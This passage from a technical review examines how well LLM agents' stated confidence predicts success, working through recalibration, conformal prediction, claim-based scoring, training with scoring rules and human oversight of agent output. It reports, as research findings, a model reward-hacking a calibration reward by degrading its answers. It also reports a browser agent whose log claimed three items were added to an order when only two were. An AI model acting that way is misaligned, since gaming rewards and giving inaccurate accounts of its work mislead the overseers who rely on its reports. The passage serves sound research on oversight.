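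Confidence fell during most runs, but the fall was a poor guide to whether a run would succeed. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its success rate. Yet it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. GPT's confidence fell about equally in successful and failed runs. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. In general, a lender couldn't rely on falling confidence to decide when to stop a run and call a person.

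*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found early estimates to be unreliable. Agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence predicted the outcome much better near the end, but they were still overconfident.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task where the change failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

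But some of this improvement comes from the models being more pessimistic overall. For GPT, looking for bugs lowered estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, which improves calibration without helping to distinguish successes from failures. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

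The AUROC figures deserve even more caution. All three models scored higher before the run than in the ordinary review afterwards, when they had more information, but GPT's 95% intervals overlap (0.50–0.75 before and 0.46–0.70 afterwards) and Gemini solved only 22 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower afterwards because seeing a plausible solution reassures the reviewer, which seems reasonable. The study establishes that the agents were overconfident, but not when it is best to ask them how confident they are.

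Newer models still have the problem. King and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read finished runs by three agents, including GPT-5.5, and estimate whether each had succeeded:

| Tasks | Success rate | Calibration error | Error if it had always reported 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 73% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Office systems | 39% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Long tasks with supplied skills | 49% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

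GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were about as well calibrated as answering 95% every time. More reasoning may not improve calibration much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that it barely changed how much agents overestimated their final scores, whereas giving them more information about the task reduced the error.

### Overconfident on hard tasks, underconfident on easy ones

If confidence stays high however hard the task is, overconfidence will be worst on the hardest tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on single questions, using 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six question sets. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on a law-school logic test, where they scored an average of 59%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science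 and reading questions.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the study also included a task in which only the difficulty changed. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the true probability. The models reported 34% for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when it was 92%.

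People make the same error, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It may be largely statistical, because confidence is a noisy guide to success and varies less than success does, so it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The effect was much smaller in the five reasoning models, whose confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

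*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) also found underconfidence, in a more realistic setting. Four agents predicted 104 football matches, and all four were underconfident in their favoured result. Favourites did unusually well in that tournament, so this may be partly luck. Gemini had the lowest calibration error for its favoured result but the worst Brier score, because of how it spread its probability over all the possible results.

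A lender therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's confidence is always too high, or subtract a fixed amount from it. Lowering every confidence figure by nine points would make the calibration of the models in the May study worse on easy questions and barely improve it on the hardest ones.

### Correcting the figures afterwards

Recalibration corrects each reported confidence using a rule fitted on cases whose outcomes are known. The common methods convert the reported confidence $c$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, adjust it, and turn the result back into a probability with $\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$.

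Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(z/T)$$

Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence figure towards 50%, which assumes that the agent errs in the same way on both sides of 50%. No positive value of $T$ can move a figure across 50%, so temperature scaling cannot turn GPT's 73% into 35%.

Platt scaling fits two numbers and can shift all the figures up or down as well:

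$$\hat{p} = \sigma(az + b)$$

It assumes that success depends on confidence through an S-shaped curve of this form.

Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence never means a lower chance of success. Among all the functions $f$ that never decrease, it chooses the one that minimises

$$\sum_j \bigl(f(c_j) - y_j\bigr)^2$$

This flexibility also allows it to fit noise when there are few cases.

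The table shows what the three rules do to the 200 loan decisions:

| Reported | Success rate | Temperature ($T$ = 2.3) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Calibration error left | | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Temperature scaling corrects the figures at 0.9 but makes those at 0.7, which were already correct, worse. Isotonic regression leaves no error, but that is guaranteed here because the table uses the same decisions for fitting and testing. A fair test would use the next 200 decisions. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) follows sound practice by fitting every part of its method, including the calibration, without the cases kept back for testing.

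All three rules also assume that future cases will resemble past ones. If the lender fitted its rule when 40 of every 100 applicants at 0.9 had two jobs, the rule would be wrong once that number fell to 10. An update to the model or the income tool could also make the rule wrong.

Recalibration doesn't always need much data. Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to one model's confidence on factual questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Fitting it on 1,000 questions cut the calibration error from 64% to 6%. With 50 questions the result was almost the same, but with ten the error was still 24%.

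Kaddour and colleagues report an even better result. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates after the run cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from looking for bugs. However, they don't say how they fitted the scaling or whether they tested it on separate tasks. If they had fitted it on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would typically have differed by seven or eight percentage points, so an error of 0.01 would have been very unlikely. They probably tested it on the tasks used for fitting, or used cross-validation, which tests each group of tasks with a rule fitted on the others.

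An error of 0.01 is also less impressive than it seems. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's estimates contained little information about which tasks would succeed. A fitted rule would have moved nearly all of them to around 35%, and always reporting 35% would have given an error of 0 on those tasks. The result does support the narrower conclusion that looking for bugs gave GPT nothing that a simple downward correction couldn't.

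### Why recalibration can't add discrimination

Temperature and Platt scaling normally preserve the order of the confidence figures. If the agent gave one decision 0.9 and another 0.7, the first still has the higher figure after scaling, so the AUROC can't change. Isotonic regression can turn different figures into ties but can't reorder them. If higher confidence went with *lower* success, Platt scaling could reverse the whole ranking, but it still couldn't separate two decisions with the same figure. In Raghu and colleagues' tests on customer-service tasks, Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.3 standard errors, but it changed by 43 standard errors a score that also measures the size of the figures.

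*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but must be recalibrated before it can serve as a probability. That is right when the ranking is good. When the ranking is close to chance, as in most of Kaddour and colleagues' results, recalibration produces nearly the same figure for every case. That figure is calibrated, but it doesn't help people decide which cases to check.

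On the factual questions, for example, isotonic regression cut Llama 3.3's calibration error from 68% to 1.5% and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.02. Never acting on any answer would have scored 0, and always reporting Llama's average success rate of 19.4% as its confidence would also have scored 0.02. Recalibration removed the harm from trusting Llama's confidence, but the recalibrated confidence was of almost no use in deciding which answers to act on.

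The lender has to add information to improve discrimination. Suppose it corrects the 0.9 confidence figures separately for applicants with one job and applicants with two. The agent was right 90% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, so the corrected figures would be 0.9 and 0.4. With the other decisions corrected as before, the AUROC on the 200 decisions would rise from 0.54 to 0.73. The agent's confidence didn't reflect this difference, but every application includes the number of jobs. Estimators that use the whole run, such as the one in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), search it for such information automatically.

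### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to use past cases. Instead of correcting a probability, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 80% of the time. For the loan, the set can be "refuse", "approve" or both, and the lender could send every case with both answers to a person. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

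1. For each of the $n$ past decisions, the lender computes 1 minus the confidence the agent gave to the *correct* answer. A refusal at 0.9 scores 0.1 if it was right. If it was wrong, the agent had given approval only 0.1, so the score is 0.9.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, it takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as its limit.
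3. For a new application, it computes the score that each answer would have if it were correct, and keeps every answer whose score is within the limit.

The method works without calibrated confidence or a curve of any particular shape, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one are as alike as if somebody had shuffled them together. A new version of the model or a change in the applicants breaks this assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds. The lender also needs a set of checked cases, which can be expensive. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that, on factual questions, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed did as well as a split-conformal rule and didn't need a set of checked cases.

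The guarantee can also be of little use if the agent's confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. For a 90% guarantee on the loan audit, the limit is the 181st of the 200 scores, which is 0.9. Both answers are then within the limit for every application, so the lender would have to send them all to a person.

For an 80% guarantee, the limit is 0.7. The method then gives a single answer for the 100 decisions at 0.9 and both answers for the rest. The set contains the right answer 85% of the time, which meets the guarantee, but only because a set with both answers always contains the right one. Of the decisions with a single answer, which are the ones left to the agent, only 70% are right.

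## Methods for producing a calibrated confidence

Recalibration and conformal prediction both depend on the agent's original confidence figure, so the lender may need a better one to start from. The main ways of getting one differ in what they require:

| Method | What it requires | When the lender can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | One extra question | It always can |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Several more runs of the same task | Runs are expensive, or have effects that nobody should repeat |
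| The agent's token probabilities | The probability the model gave each token it wrote | The provider hides them |
| A second model's probabilities | An open model, and the text the agent saw | The agent's software doesn't reveal that text |
| Features of the whole run | Token probabilities and a few hundred checked runs | Either is missing |
| Training on outcomes | The model's weights and many runs with known outcomes | The lender rents its model |

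### Asking, repeating and reading probabilities

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the first three methods on the same runs, using five models and 478 tool-use tasks. To measure agreement, they ran each task three more times with some randomness. One of their measures divides the number of tools that two runs have in common by the number that appear in either. Another uses a model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. For token probabilities, a common choice is the geometric mean over the $L$ tokens of an action,

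$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

because the plain product is close to zero for any long action.

Agreement was often the best predictor of success, and asking the model was usually the best of the methods that needed little compute. How well token probabilities predicted success depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined them across steps. For one model on telecom tasks, the product of the first action's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.23, while averaging the same measure over all actions gave 0.73. The samples were small, with typical margins of error of 0.10 either way, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. No method was reliable for every model and task.

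In the loan case, agreement between runs would not reveal the missing employer. If the lender ran the application three more times, the income tool would return €1,900 each time, and the agent would probably refuse each time. Perfect agreement would show that the agent is consistent, but all four runs would use the same incomplete income figure.

### Splitting success into claims

Agents asked for one overall figure tend to give one that is far too high, as Kaddour and colleagues found. In October 2026, King and colleagues proposed asking a model several smaller questions instead. Their method, Confidence Reasoning Graphs, needs only the text of one finished run. It borrows its structure from assurance cases and has four steps:

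1. A model splits the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims until it can check each one separately. Each claim should be necessary for success, and together they should be sufficient. The model may also restate a general claim in terms of the particular task.
2. The model attaches evidence from the trace to each claim and cites the entries. It labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it, or showing that the agent never verified it.
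3. In a separate call for each claim, a model estimates the probability that the claim is true. It sees the evidence and a shortened trace that keeps the cited entries in full.
4. Software multiplies the probabilities.

For the refused loan, with invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly payments are €830 | The application supports it | 0.98 |
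| The applicant's real income is below €2,075 | The tool's €1,900 supports it, the stated €2,600 undermines it, and the agent never verified the second job | 0.60 |
| The 40% limit applies to this loan | The lender's instructions support it | 0.97 |

$$0.98 \times 0.60 \times 0.97 = 0.57$$

The agent reported 0.85. The lower figure is a better reason to check this loan, and the breakdown shows that the reviewer should start with the income.

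The breakdown also helps when the estimate is wrong. In one of King and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to open a support case with a status the system didn't accept, then corrected the mistake and completed the task. The graph recorded the mistake but not the correction. It gave the claim about following policy a probability of 0.10, which lowered the overall estimate to 0.08. A reviewer who looked up the cited step could find the correction and overrule the estimate.

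### What the claims method achieves

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents built on three models. With Qwen-3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, making the estimates, the results were:

| | Software | Office systems | Long tasks with supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success rate | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Calibration error, asking directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error, claims | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
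| AUROC, asking directly | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, claims | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BAS, asking directly | 0.27 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| BAS, claims | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The method greatly improves calibration, but with this estimator it hardly improves the ranking of runs, and on software tasks it makes the ranking worse. On 304 software runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, calibration error also fell, from 0.19 to 0.11, but AUROC, which measures ranking, dropped from 0.64 to 0.54. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimator, AUROC rose on all three sets of tasks, from 0.50–0.57 to 0.62–0.67.

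Always reporting the agents' average success rate would have given a BAS of about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15, slightly better than the claims method on all three sets. The method was therefore about as useful as knowing the average for deciding which runs to accept. That still helps a lender with a new agent, who doesn't know its success rate, because the method needs no checked runs. Its average confidence was 0.70, 0.39 and 0.48, very close to the true rates.

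The advantage shrinks once the lender has checked some decisions. When King and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every method, using separate runs to fit it, the claims method had a BAS of 0.36, 0.10 and 0.16, compared with 0.34, 0.07 and 0.15 for asking directly.

One baseline from the previous section used a second model's probability for the agent's last action. It was well calibrated but couldn't rank software runs, and it did no better at ranking the long tasks, where its AUROC was 0.46 and its calibration error was 0.16. Even so, its BAS on software tasks was 0.36, almost equal to the claims method's 0.37.

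The method is at least cheap. With Qwen, an estimate cost $0.04–0.07, while the runs themselves cost between $0.15 and $1.06 on average.

### Is it right to multiply?

King and colleagues tested which part of the method matters on 495 further runs:

| Version | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in terms of claims, then give one figure | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Build the graph, then give one figure | 0.35 | 0.61 |
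| Build the graph, score each claim and multiply | 0.10 | 0.68 |

They credit the improvement in calibration to scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores, since building the graph did little by itself. In another of their tests, on the office tasks in this set, averaging the claims' scores gave a calibration error of 0.51, taking the lowest gave 0.28, and multiplying them gave 0.13, so most of the improvement comes from the multiplication. For ranking, the lowest score did better than the product (0.72 against 0.67), which suggests that a lender choosing which loans to check could sort them by the score of their weakest claim.

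Multiplying confidences across claims lowers the overall figure with every claim that is less than certain. This counteracts a model's overconfidence, but not necessarily by the right amount. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimator, average confidence on the office tasks was 15%, far below the success rate of 39%.

The product is the correct probability only if the claims are independent, given the trace. Without that assumption, the probability $P$ that all $m$ claims hold can lie anywhere in the range

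$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\Bigr) \le P \le \min_i p_i$$

For the loan, this range is 0.55 to 0.60 because only one claim is in real doubt, so the assumption hardly matters. For a task with ten claims at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

Overlapping claims make the product too low. Suppose the model had added a fourth claim in the loan example, "the tool found every employer", also at 0.60. The estimate would fall from 0.57 to 0.34, although the new claim mostly repeats the doubt about income. The claim also isn't necessary for the refusal to be right, because the refusal would still be right if the tool had missed a job that paid €100 a month.

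King and colleagues had three models judge a sample of graphs and found that few neighbouring claims overlapped, but many claims were unnecessary. On the office tasks, the judges found claims necessary in 65–80% of checks on GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs, but in only 42–64% of checks on Qwen's. Yet Qwen's estimates were much better calibrated. This suggests that good calibration depends less on breaking the task down correctly than on how much the multiplication happens to lower the estimates.

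Multiplying the confidence figures for an agent's steps has the same problem. If each of two steps is right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of runs if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that step errors in real runs are correlated. Multiplying perfectly calibrated figures for the steps therefore doesn't guarantee a calibrated figure for the run.

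### Learning from the whole run

A lender with token probabilities and some checked decisions can learn which patterns tend to precede failure. Zhang and colleagues do this in Holistic Trajectory Calibration (January 2026), which calculates 48 features from a run. The features cover how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how the first and last steps look, and how long the run is. A logistic model turns the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability:

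$$c = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because such runs are scarce. With 100–400 runs on factual questions, the simple model made smaller errors than neural networks, and its results varied much less. One version discards features that add little.

The table compares that version with two simpler methods, giving calibration error first and AUROC second:

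| Questions | Asking the model | Token probabilities of the last step | Features of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual (SimpleQA) | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.07 / 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.10 / 0.71 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

Both calibration and ranking improved on the first two sets. On the hardest questions, where the agent rarely succeeded, the calibration error almost disappeared but the ranking barely improved, so the model seems mainly to have learned the agent's low success rate. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on these questions, which left an error of about 0.43. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence estimate from one side of 50% to the other, so Platt scaling, which can, would have been a fairer comparison.

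No single feature predicted failure everywhere. The strongest feature most often came from the first or last step, especially on the science questions. On the factual questions, the useful features were spread more evenly across the steps.

Whether a fitted model works on new tasks depends on how similar they are to the tasks it was fitted on. A model fitted on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.07 on another set of factual questions, slightly better than a model fitted on that set. On the science questions its error was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a model fitted on them. A model fitted on multiple-choice reasoning questions had an error of 0.50 on the very hard questions, compared with 0.03 for a model fitted on those.

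That last failure looks less serious because the transferred model ranked the runs as well as the other model did, with an AUROC of 0.64 for both. Only the level of its confidence figures was wrong, and a small number of checked runs might be enough to correct that.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general model on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of harder tasks for agents. It was better calibrated than a model fitted on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but ranked runs less well (0.65 against 0.69). A lender with no checked runs could reasonably start with the general model if the agent's token probabilities are available.

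The method would probably miss the fault in the loan run. Once the tool has returned €1,900, the agent's next tokens are easy to predict, so the run would look steady and confident. The features measure only how predictable the model's text is, so they can't show whether the tool's answer was complete.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Frontier providers often hide token probabilities. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get round this by running a smaller open model alongside the agent. The second model reads the same context, the same tool descriptions and the action the agent proposes. Software then takes four measurements from its probabilities:

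- The verdict is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the action is correct.
- Teacher forcing measures how likely the second model finds the exact values that the agent put into the tool call.
- Request-PMI is $\log P(\text{values} \mid \text{everything}) - \log P(\text{values} \mid \text{everything but the request})$. It is high when the user's request makes the values more likely, and it discounts values that would be likely anyway.
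- Tool-choice competition tests whether the second model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

The probability a model assigns to its verdict can be more informative than the confidence it states. When Zhao and colleagues switched a 32-billion-parameter model from stated confidence to the probability of its verdict, AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

The second model's verdict was only slightly better than the agent's own stated confidence, by 0.022 across five datasets. The most striking result was on hard programming problems, where the verdict scored 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence 0.598. But that result used a large open model, not a small one, and covered only 139 solutions.

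How request-PMI compared with repeated sampling depended on the agent. Two closed frontier models repeated the same call in 94–96% of samples, so agreement between samples contained little information and scored 0.57–0.62, while request-PMI scored 0.72–0.77. With two open models that varied more, agreement scored 0.76–0.81 and request-PMI had no clear advantage. This helps explain why agreement did so well in Bouchard and Chauhan's study, which resampled whole runs, mostly by smaller open models.

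Each measurement also fails on some kinds of error. When a required value was missing from the request, the verdict scored 0.52, close to chance, and teacher forcing scored 0.57. Averaging the measurements raised the score to about 0.62, and combining them with a fitted rule raised it to 0.70. Wrong calls sometimes have a higher likelihood than correct ones, because the usual value is the wrong one in those cases. The second model needs no training, but the lender still needs some labelled cases to find out whether a high value on each measurement indicates a correct call or a wrong one.

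Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader could judge from the call, the context and the tool descriptions. The missing employer falls largely outside that limit. The second model could in principle notice if the agent's query had named only one of the application's two employers, but if the query was fine and the tool's database had a gap, the model could not detect that from the text.

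Zhao and colleagues' method and King and colleagues' near-chance baseline both use a second model's probabilities, but the baseline used the likelihood of the agent's last action to forecast the whole run. Zhao and colleagues mostly predict whether one particular call is right, which is much easier to judge from the call itself.

Zhao and colleagues also tried returning the confidence figure to the agent with each tool result. Success rose from 40% to 52% on command-line tasks and from 60% to 73% on app-based tasks. Random numbers worked just as well on the app-based tasks, but the real figures beat them by eight percentage points on the command-line tasks. The researchers explain that programs in the app-based tasks usually produced an error message when they failed, so the agent already had information about what was wrong. The figures helped where errors produced no message, as with the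 incomplete €1,900.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A lender that can train its own model can reward the agent for reporting its true chance of success. Let $c$ be the reported confidence and $Y$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward is $1 - (c - Y)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
E[r] &= 1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 \\
&= 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2
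\end{aligned}$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero exactly when $c = p$, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of success. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The more obvious reward $1 - |c - Y|$ is not proper. Under it, an agent with a 60% chance of success would expect 0.52 for reporting 0.6 and 0.60 for reporting 1.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an experiment that applied the Brier reward to every step of a run, comparing each step's confidence with the eventual outcome. The agent used a seven-billion-parameter model and learned from recorded runs. The first two columns of figures show how well its confidence then predicted the outcome of other recorded runs:

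| Tasks | AUROC before training | After training | Step number and output length only | After training, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Simulated online shop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training improved how well the agent's confidence separated success from failure, from near chance to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better on two of the three sets. The step number is informative because an agent that is still working at step 30 has probably got stuck. The last column shows that training also taught the agent something beyond these two cues, especially in the online shop. Lin and colleagues found that, in models without such training, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the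 step number.

Another experiment trained the agent while it worked on household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.05–0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning the average success rate. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%.

Over the first three steps, where the step number carries almost no information, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. Training did not detectably improve the ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, except in the text games, where it helped slightly early in the run.

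Recognising hard tasks would be very useful to the lender, because training could teach the agent to report lower confidence for applicants with two jobs. The agent might still be unable to tell for which of these applicants the tool had missed the second employer.

The experiment also compared reward formulas in the online shop. Proper and improper formulas gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88. The choice may still matter, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and an improper reward could push them all towards 0 or 1 without changing that order.

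### Overconfidence depends on the tool

To find out how search and code interpreters affect confidence, Xuan and colleagues compared a three-billion-parameter model without tools, the same model with instructions to use a tool, and a version trained to use it. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that all three got wrong. The average confidence in those wrong answers was:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
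|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (NQ) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Factual, in several steps (HotpotQA) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search raised the agent's confidence because a search nearly always returns something, which the agent takes as a sign that its answer is right. They suggest that code lowered its confidence because a faulty program often produces an error message.

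The effect is a matter of degree, since 87% confidence in a wrong answer is still far too high. Xuan and colleagues also tested each tool on only one kind of question with one small model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to frontier agents.

They then tried to correct the overconfidence by training, and found that a proper scoring rule can sharply reduce accuracy. With a reward of 1 for a right answer minus the full Brier penalty, the small model's calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking.

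An agent that reports its confidence honestly expects a reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of success. Raising that chance from 0 to 20% would gain it only 0.04, so it has little incentive to attempt hard questions properly when it can answer badly and report low confidence. Honest reporting maximizes the expected reward for a given answer, but the reward doesn't ensure that the agent looks for a good answer.

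Xuan and colleagues' solution is to make every right answer earn more than any wrong one. With $q$ as the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Honest confidence still maximises this if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. The small model's accuracy rose slightly to 46%, but its calibration error was 0.30, so most of the overconfidence remained. The first reward did not reduce accuracy in every case. A larger model improved on the same questions, although it got much worse on unfamiliar ones. A lender that trains for calibration should therefore also track accuracy.

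### Passing confidence between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's confidence becomes evidence for the next. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents in pairs. The first agent passes on an answer, its evidence and a probability that the answer is right. The second learns to use that probability and attaches one to its own answer.

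In the finished system, they then hid the first agent's probability or replaced it with a random number. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer and the Brier score of the confidence attached to it:

| Probability passed on | Research questions in several steps | Review of a mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's own | 59.0% / 0.19 | 78.7% / 0.08 |
| Hidden | 50.0% / 0.30 | 77.4% / 0.16 |
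| Random | 49.3% / 0.31 | 73.1% / 0.26 |

A wrong probability affected both the second agent's answer and its confidence in that answer. In the mathematics task, a random probability misled the second agent and did much more harm than showing no probability, because without one the agent could still judge the solution on its merits.

These agents had learned to rely on the probability, so removing it was bound to hurt their performance. Pairs trained without exchanging probabilities are a fairer comparison. They reached 47.5% on the research questions and 72.9% on mathematics, still well below the full system.

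Passing a poorly calibrated probability to another agent can be worse than passing none. When Fan and colleagues removed the part of the training that most directly calibrates the second agent's probabilities, accuracy in a set-up with two first-stage agents fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a system that exchanged no probabilities. In their other three set-ups, the poorly calibrated version was still more accurate than the system without probabilities.

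Errors build up along longer chains. Without shared probabilities, the system's final confidence had a Brier score of 0.52 on questions that needed three agents in a row and 0.67 on those that needed four. With shared probabilities, the scores were 0.19 and 0.17. The longer chains still gave mostly wrong answers, with an accuracy of only 20% for four agents, but the final agent's confidence was low enough to reflect this.

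Suppose the lender split its loan agent in two, with one agent finding the applicant's income and the other deciding on the loan. If the first reported "€1,900, 95% confident", the second would check the ratio, find nothing wrong and refuse the loan with high confidence. It would have a reason to ask for payslips if the first instead reported "€1,900, one of two employers found, 60% confident". In Fan and colleagues' research tasks, agents that received a low probability ran more searches before answering.

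## How users respond to explanations and confidence figures

People respond to confidence figures less reliably than Fan and colleagues' agents did. In most experiments so far, explanations and confidence figures changed how sure people felt about an AI's work but did little to help them tell right results from wrong ones.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fall short: over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. As rates, they are

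$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

A study has to report both rates, because anything that just makes people more trusting will lower the second and raise the first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter version that counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it. In the loan example, an employee who upholds the refusal without checking for the second job is over-relying on the agent if the applicant really earns €2,075 or more.

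### Finding errors in a browser agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the agent's normal display, which showed its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants found this long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In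 another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked whether the agent had met each one, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

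| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display did best, but the difference is less certain than it looks. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, and each display came with its own tasks, so the specification display may have had easier ones. People also took longest with the specification display.

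For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original display, and judged two right and two wrong answers with each.

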